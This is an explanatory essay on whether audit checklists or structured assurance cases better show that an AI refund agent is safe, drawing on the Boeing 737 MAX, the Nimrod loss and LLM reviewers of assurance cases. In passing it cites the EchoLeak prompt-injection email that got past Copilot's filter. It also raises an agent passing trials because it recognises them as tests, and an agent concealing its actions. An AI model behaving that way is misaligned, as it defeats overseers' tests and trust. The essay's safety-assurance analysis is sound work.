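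Neither study assigned hospitals at random, so changes unrelated to the list could have affected either result. Ontario's hospitals also started with a lower death rate, which left less room for improvement. How the hospitals introduced the list probably mattered too. In the 2009 study, local teams trained the staff, and observers recorded whether six basic safety steps took place. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57%, so the list changed what happened in the operating theatre. Ontario's hospitals reported very high compliance, but a completed form doesn't show that the surgeon stopped to listen. An auditor relies on the same kind of record when they accept the shop's completed morning checklist as proof that somebody was on duty to approve refunds.

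### Finding faults and confirming controls

The reviewers in the inspection experiments had to notice a fault that nobody had pointed out to them, whereas much of an auditor's work is testing for faults that the checklist already describes. An auditor checking the item "the refund tool refuses an approval it has already used" knows to try reusing an approval, and needs only the access and discipline to do it. Poor results for checklists in code review are therefore weak evidence against such items. They aren't evidence in favour of them either, because none of these experiments measured whether confirming a list of controls reduces losses.

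The experiments apply more directly to the people who draft the list, since someone had to notice that five $96 refunds would each fall below the $100 threshold. The studies of scenarios and perspectives suggest giving the drafters different jobs. One could plan a theft from the refund agent, another could try to approve 40 requests on a busy Friday, and a third could work out how to recover the money after a mistake. Hatton's figures support using at least two drafters and being sceptical of a list written by one person, however experienced.

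They also apply to items that require the auditor's judgment, such as whether each note in the agent's memory agrees with the email it came from. Two auditors using the same list could differ on these items as widely as Hatton's engineers did.

EchoLeak shows how different the two tasks can be. An auditor of Copilot in early 2025 could have correctly confirmed that the filter for injected instructions was running and that the browser loaded images only from approved addresses, but Aim's email would still have worked.

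## Can every item pass while the agent is still unsafe?

Yes, an agent can pass every item and still be unsafe, even without an attack as clever as EchoLeak. The list can omit a hazard, controls that work individually can fail in combination, a requirement can be wrong, and people can satisfy an item without serving its purpose. The refund agent passes all its audit items in each of the following cases.

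A customer writes that the plug of a new lamp melted and asks for a $40 refund. The agent checks the order, refunds the right amount to the right card and closes the case. It has already done the same for eleven other customers. A support employee would probably have reported the problem by now, but no checklist item covers what the agent should report, so the shop keeps selling a lamp that could start a fire.

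The agent also resends any approval request left unanswered for 30 minutes, so that customers don't wait forever. The finance employee comes back from lunch, finds two requests for the same $300 refund and approves both. Each approval is unexpired, unused and correct, so the refund tool pays $600. The gate, the binding, the single-use rule and the expiry time all worked, but none of them limits the shop's total refund on one order.

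The refund policy accepts a photograph as proof of damage. The agent always asks for one and the approver always looks at it. But anyone can now generate a convincing picture of a broken chair in seconds, so the requirement no longer stops a dishonest customer, even when everyone follows it.

Finally, the ownership item requires someone to answer a test alert within an hour. After one late reply, an engineer writes a script that acknowledges every alert. The item passes the next audit with a response time of two seconds, but nobody would read a real alert.

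A longer checklist would help with the melted plug but do little about the photograph, and the extra work might make scripts like the engineer's more tempting.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed soon after take-off, killing all 346 people on board. The aircraft had a software function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020), MCAS activated in both cases because a single angle-of-attack sensor had failed. This sensor measures the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, and its false readings indicated that the nose was too high.

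Two official inquiries allow a more exact version of the common claim that the Boeing 737 MAX complied with the rules and crashed anyway. A team from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other countries or regions wrote the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

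| Question | What the inquiries found |
|---|---|
| Did Boeing and the FAA follow the rules for treating the MAX as a modified 737 and choosing which regulations applied? | Yes, according to the joint reviewers. |
| Did MCAS comply with those regulations? | An unfinished FAA review from February 2019 found no noncompliance. The joint reviewers found the documents so fragmented that it was hard to tell, and wanted the FAA to recheck compliance with three regulations, on stalls, flight guidance and the flight manual. |
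| Could MCAS rely on one sensor? | The House committee says this contradicted an FAA requirement. The joint reviewers say it would fall short of FAA guidance if MCAS formed part of a system for identifying stalls, which they could not rule out. |

Boeing and the FAA went through a long process of showing that the MAX complied with regulations, much of it as the rules required, and the hazard remained. The evidence doesn't establish that the aircraft was fully compliant. But Christopher Hart, who chaired the joint review, wrote that regulations can't cover every scenario in a complex aircraft, so complying with all of them "does not necessarily ensure safety".

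The FAA's own work after the first crash shows that an aircraft can pass a compliance review and still be unsafe. Late in 2018, FAA staff estimated that the MAX fleet would have another 15 fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS. About two months later, the draft review found no noncompliance. The reviewers noted only that the FAA had accepted some of Boeing's assumptions, and that some of the evidence was in emails and internal documents that could not be traced from the certification plans.

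One gap in the safety assessment concerned the sensor. For a modified aircraft, Boeing had to examine each change and whatever the change affected. The sensor was the same as on the previous 737 and MCAS did not affect it, so it fell outside the examination, even though it affected MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended adding "areas affecting the change" to the process. The shop could make the same mistake with its order database. Suppose the database has always listed a few delivered parcels as missing. That did little harm while employees read the entries and made a phone call, but the shop could lose money once an agent pays refunds based on those entries.

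Boeing's analysis of sensor failures covered only the worst combination, in which one sensor stops working and the other gives false readings. That combination was already catastrophic without MCAS, so Boeing did not update the analysis after adding MCAS. The joint reviewers concluded that studying the worst case had hidden the danger of a lesser failure, a single false reading.

The MCAS safety assessment also did not cover later design changes. Boeing first designed MCAS for steep turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds during flight tests. The assessment stopped at revision C of the requirements, which had only the high-speed values, but the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E. Boeing had reasoned that high speed was the critical case, and the reviewers found no documented safety analysis of the later revisions.

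The crew was the main protection against a false activation. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so it would move about 1.1 degrees in that time, which a pilot should be able to overcome. The reviewers found no studies that supported the four-second assumption. It came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know what failure to expect. A NASA study had measured much longer times in airline pilots. According to the House staff, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing also judged repeated activations to be no worse than one, because it assumed that the crew would undo each of them. During certification, however, the description of MCAS disappeared from the draft flight crew manual. FAA (2021) later listed the single sensor and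 the repeated commands as its first two safety issues.

Even the arithmetic met its target in a questionable way. For a "hazardous" failure of MCAS, the probability had to be no higher than 10⁻⁷. The assessment multiplied the probability of the failure by 10⁻³, the assumed chance that the aircraft would be flying in a certain part of its range of speeds and manoeuvres:

*10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷*

A failure probability of 10⁻⁴ was therefore good enough. The reviewers thought the factor of 10⁻³ was meant for choosing test flights and didn't belong in this calculation. Without it, the system would have had to be a thousand times as reliable.

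The MAX combines all the ways described for the refund agent in which a system can pass its checks and still be unsafe. An old sensor and a new function were dangerous together, the analysis omitted a hazard, and the assumption about pilots was wrong. Some Boeing engineers also told the reviewers that their process was to meet individual requirements, without necessarily appreciating the safety purpose behind them. The hazard assessment seemed to document an existing design when it should have helped to shape it. Tracing code to requirements, as DO-178C requires, would not have exposed any of these problems.

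### Safety work that became paperwork

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft, XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had touched a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage without automatic fire suppression.

The Nimrod aircraft had a safety case, a document arguing that it was safe to fly. The manufacturers spent four years on the document and charged several hundred thousand pounds for it. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls that 40% of the risks in it were still open or poorly mitigated, including the one that caused a fatal accident. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in writing the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed. The handover and sign-off took place during a slide presentation.

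Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and wrote *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In a passage reproduced in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, he says the safety case became a "tick-box" exercise because people widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of successful flying. He concludes that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss. Nobody can test that, but it is plausible, because fuel beside a pipe at 400 degrees is a fairly obvious hazard. According to Defence Equipment & Support, the British military's procurement body, the review led to an independent regulator for military aviation.

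Auditors of such documents often did no better. Haddon-Cave cites evidence from an inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London, where a former railway inspector complained that audits "tended to chase paper trails" and seldom examined whether the safety case itself was adequate.

In *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety* (2017), Rae and Alexander call a safety activity "probatively blind" if it makes people more confident in a system but had no real chance of revealing a problem. Suppose an engineer at the shop adjusts the agent's instructions until it refuses all 50 attack emails, then reruns the same 50 every month. The clean monthly reports reassure the managers, but they could hardly have come out any other way. A clean trial on 300 new emails drawn at random does provide evidence, because it could have turned up a wrong refund. Before each activity, the shop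 can check for blindness by writing down a result that would make it change or stop the agent. If nobody can think of one, the activity provides no evidence of safety.

### Arguing from the items to a conclusion

The main alternative to a checklist is an assurance case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers in safety-critical fields have used assurance cases for over fifty years. The writer of the case starts with one top claim and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. In the most common diagram format, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), rectangles hold the claims, parallelograms hold the reasoning that links them, and circles hold the evidence. A small hollow diamond marks a claim that the writer hasn't yet supported.

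Suppose the shop wants to claim that the refund agent will not wrongly pay out large sums. It first has to define a large sum, say more than $1,000 in one day from any one cause. It then lists the causes. If the list is complete and no cause exceeds $1,000 a day, the claim follows.

| Supporting claim | Evidence from checklist items | State of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| No refund above $100 leaves without a valid approval. | The eight approval items; the October reconciliation | October's three exceptions contradict the claim. The shop has to repair the faults and pass a later month. |
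| Approvers stop large refunds that nobody is owed. | The item on what the approver's screen shows | Unsupported. Approvers can see the right details, but no item tests their judgment. |
| Ordinary mistakes on small refunds cost less than $1,000 a day. | 300 clean trials on random emails | Too weak. The result allows up to 100 wrong refunds a day, or $10,000. |
| Attackers can't take $1,000 a day in small refunds. | The seven-day limit for each customer; attack trials | True of one customer account. Someone with eleven accounts could take $96 from each. |
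| Nobody uses the agent's payment credential outside the refund tool. | The items on permissions and the credential | Incomplete. The items limit what the credential can do, but don't show who has a copy. |

Even if the shop repaired October's faults and every item passed, four of the five claims would still lack enough support. Readers can't see this from the checklist alone, because an item such as the trial on random emails has a pass criterion but no stated purpose. If the trial has to support a figure of $1,000 a day, the failure rate must be below 0.1%, and showing that takes about 3,000 clean trials instead of 300.

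The claim that the list covers every cause is probably the weakest in the case. The double approval after lunch fits none of the five rows neatly, since both approvals were valid and the customer was owed the first $300. Reviewers should spend much of their time looking for causes like that.

GSN also lets the author record objections, called defeaters. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as the $480 refund that nobody approved. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. For instance, the agent may have behaved well in the 300 trials because it recognised them as tests. If the author records both kinds beside the claims, a reader can see which doubts the shop answered and which it accepted.

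Infusion pumps have been troublesome, and in 2014 guidance the FDA recommended that their makers submit a safety assurance case when they apply to sell a new pump.

### Objections to assurance cases

An assurance case can also become a paperwork exercise, as the Nimrod's safety case did. Haddon-Cave thinks the method even encourages one kind of error, because an author who starts from "the aircraft is safe" tends to collect reasons for believing it, and the argument becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy. He also cites the safety researcher Tim Kelly on the "apologetic" safety case, which explains away a known fault because a redesign would cost too much. An apologetic case for the shop's agent might read, "The approval gate fails when the service is slow, but the agent's instructions also tell it to ask."

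Haddon-Cave nevertheless calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He would rename them "risk cases", so that people argue that they have controlled the risks rather than that the system is safe. He also wants the documents to be short and written in-house with the people who operate the equipment. This seems right for the refund agent, since an outside consultant wouldn't know about the finance employee's lunch breaks. But insiders are also the most likely to think the agent is "safe anyway", so somebody independent should challenge their argument afterwards.

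Reviewing an assurance case takes a lot of work. Yu and colleagues cite an estimate that the safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. A reviewer who has to find the argument in that much material may mainly check how it is presented. The small table for the refund agent avoids that problem, but the shop would have to add detail to each row before an outsider could verify it.

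There is also little evidence that assurance cases prevent accidents, for much the same reasons as with DO-178C. Defenders can attribute any failure to a badly written case, as Haddon-Cave does with the Nimrod. He may be right, but if we judge the method only by well-written cases, no accident could ever be evidence against it.

### Language models as reviewers

If reviewing is the bottleneck, language models might help. Yu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on four published assurance cases, including one for a pump that lets patients control their own pain relief. Each model reviewed every case against four criteria: whether the links between claims and evidence are clear, whether the structure is correct, whether the wording is complete and unambiguous, and whether the argument withstands criticism. Three prompt styles and five repetitions brought the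 total to 960 reviews.

The pump case contains an unsupported claim that the designers have mitigated "overinfusion" (too much of the drug). DeepSeek-R1 flagged this and suggested adding test results or a hazard analysis. Gemini flagged it too, but wrongly added that the claim about underinfusion also lacked support, apparently because both claims were labeled G3. All four models sometimes reported problems or cited parts of a case that didn't exist, and all of them missed some unsupported claims.

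One of the researchers rated the reviews for usefulness, from 1 (best) to 5. DeepSeek-R1, the best model overall, averaged 1.9 for checking structure and 3.0 for criticising the argument when given step-by-step instructions and an example. It was better at finding duplicate labels than at judging whether the evidence was sufficient, which is mostly what an auditor needs help with.

The models also graded the assurance cases. Their average grades were similar, but they rarely agreed on a particular case. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. Kappa can exaggerate disagreement when most grades are close together, as they were here, but the result gives no reason to trust a single model's grade.

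Yu and colleagues conclude that people still have to check and refine the reviews. The models they tested are now well behind the best available, so the error rates are out of date. Two of the reasons for keeping people involved depend less on the models' ability. The models received the argument without the documents it cited, and they flagged items that a person with those documents would have known were fine. The researchers also had no agreed list of the flaws in each case, so they couldn't measure what share any model found. A stronger model might write a more convincing review that still misses the unsupported claim about overinfusion, and a busy reader would be less likely to notice the omission.

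For the refund agent, a model could reasonably do a first check for unsupported claims, duplicate labels and mismatched figures. A person should read the argument before seeing the model's review, so that they don't miss the same problems the model did. They should also open the evidence.

### Why keep the checklist?

The system that approved the MAX had a strong safety record, which defenders of checklists can cite. In the letter that accompanies the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Hart credits the FAA's certification process, which relied largely on compliance with fixed requirements, with a major role in aviation's safety. Over five years, airliners worldwide had averaged one fatal crash in every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and US airlines had had one passenger death in more than ten years. These figures don't prove that compliance made flying safe, but they are some evidence that fixed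 requirements have value.

A checklist also sets a shared minimum. Someone writing an assurance case chooses what to argue, and could discuss the refund agent's judgment at length but never mention that the refund tool pays without approval. An auditor using the eight approval items would find that early in the audit. Fixed items also let a buyer compare two agents, whereas two assurance cases may divide the problem so differently that neither helps the buyer find weak points in the other.

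Checklists can also guard against forgetting. Haddon-Cave notes that the Nimrod's safety case never addressed the missing fire suppression, despite the obvious danger of fuel near hot pipes. A crude list with the question "Where fuel and heat are close together, what puts out a fire?" would at least have required an answer. Engineers already knew about that hazard from experience, and a list is an easy way to pass the lesson on to someone who wasn't there.

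UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, combines the two methods. UL, a US safety standards organisation, published the first edition in 2020. The standard requires a safety case and provides long lists of prompts, which its drafters summarise as "Did you think of that?" The prompts cover hazards, good practices and known pitfalls, and range from mandatory to recommended. The standard doesn't prescribe a design or a particular set of tests. An assessor checks whether the safety case deals with each applicable prompt and whether the developer has justified leaving others out.

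Unlike an audit item, a prompt doesn't assume a particular control. An audit item might read "Verify that the refund tool refuses an approval it has already used", and an agent without that refusal fails. With a prompt in the style of UL 4600, a reviewer would check whether the safety case considers repeated payments, including those that follow a timeout, a resent request or a second approval. The shop could answer with nonces, a limit on the total refunded for each order, or both. The prompt's broader wording would probably have led someone to find the $600 refund, which the audit item missed.

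Prompts, like audit items, depend on somebody having thought of the hazard. They are better suited to threats that are hard to turn into items, such as an agent that conceals what it does, because the developer can give an argument and admit its limits where no test exists. But a developer can also respond to every prompt with a standard paragraph. The assessor then has to judge whether each paragraph actually answers the prompt, which takes more skill than checking whether the refund tool rejected a used approval, and two assessors may well disagree.
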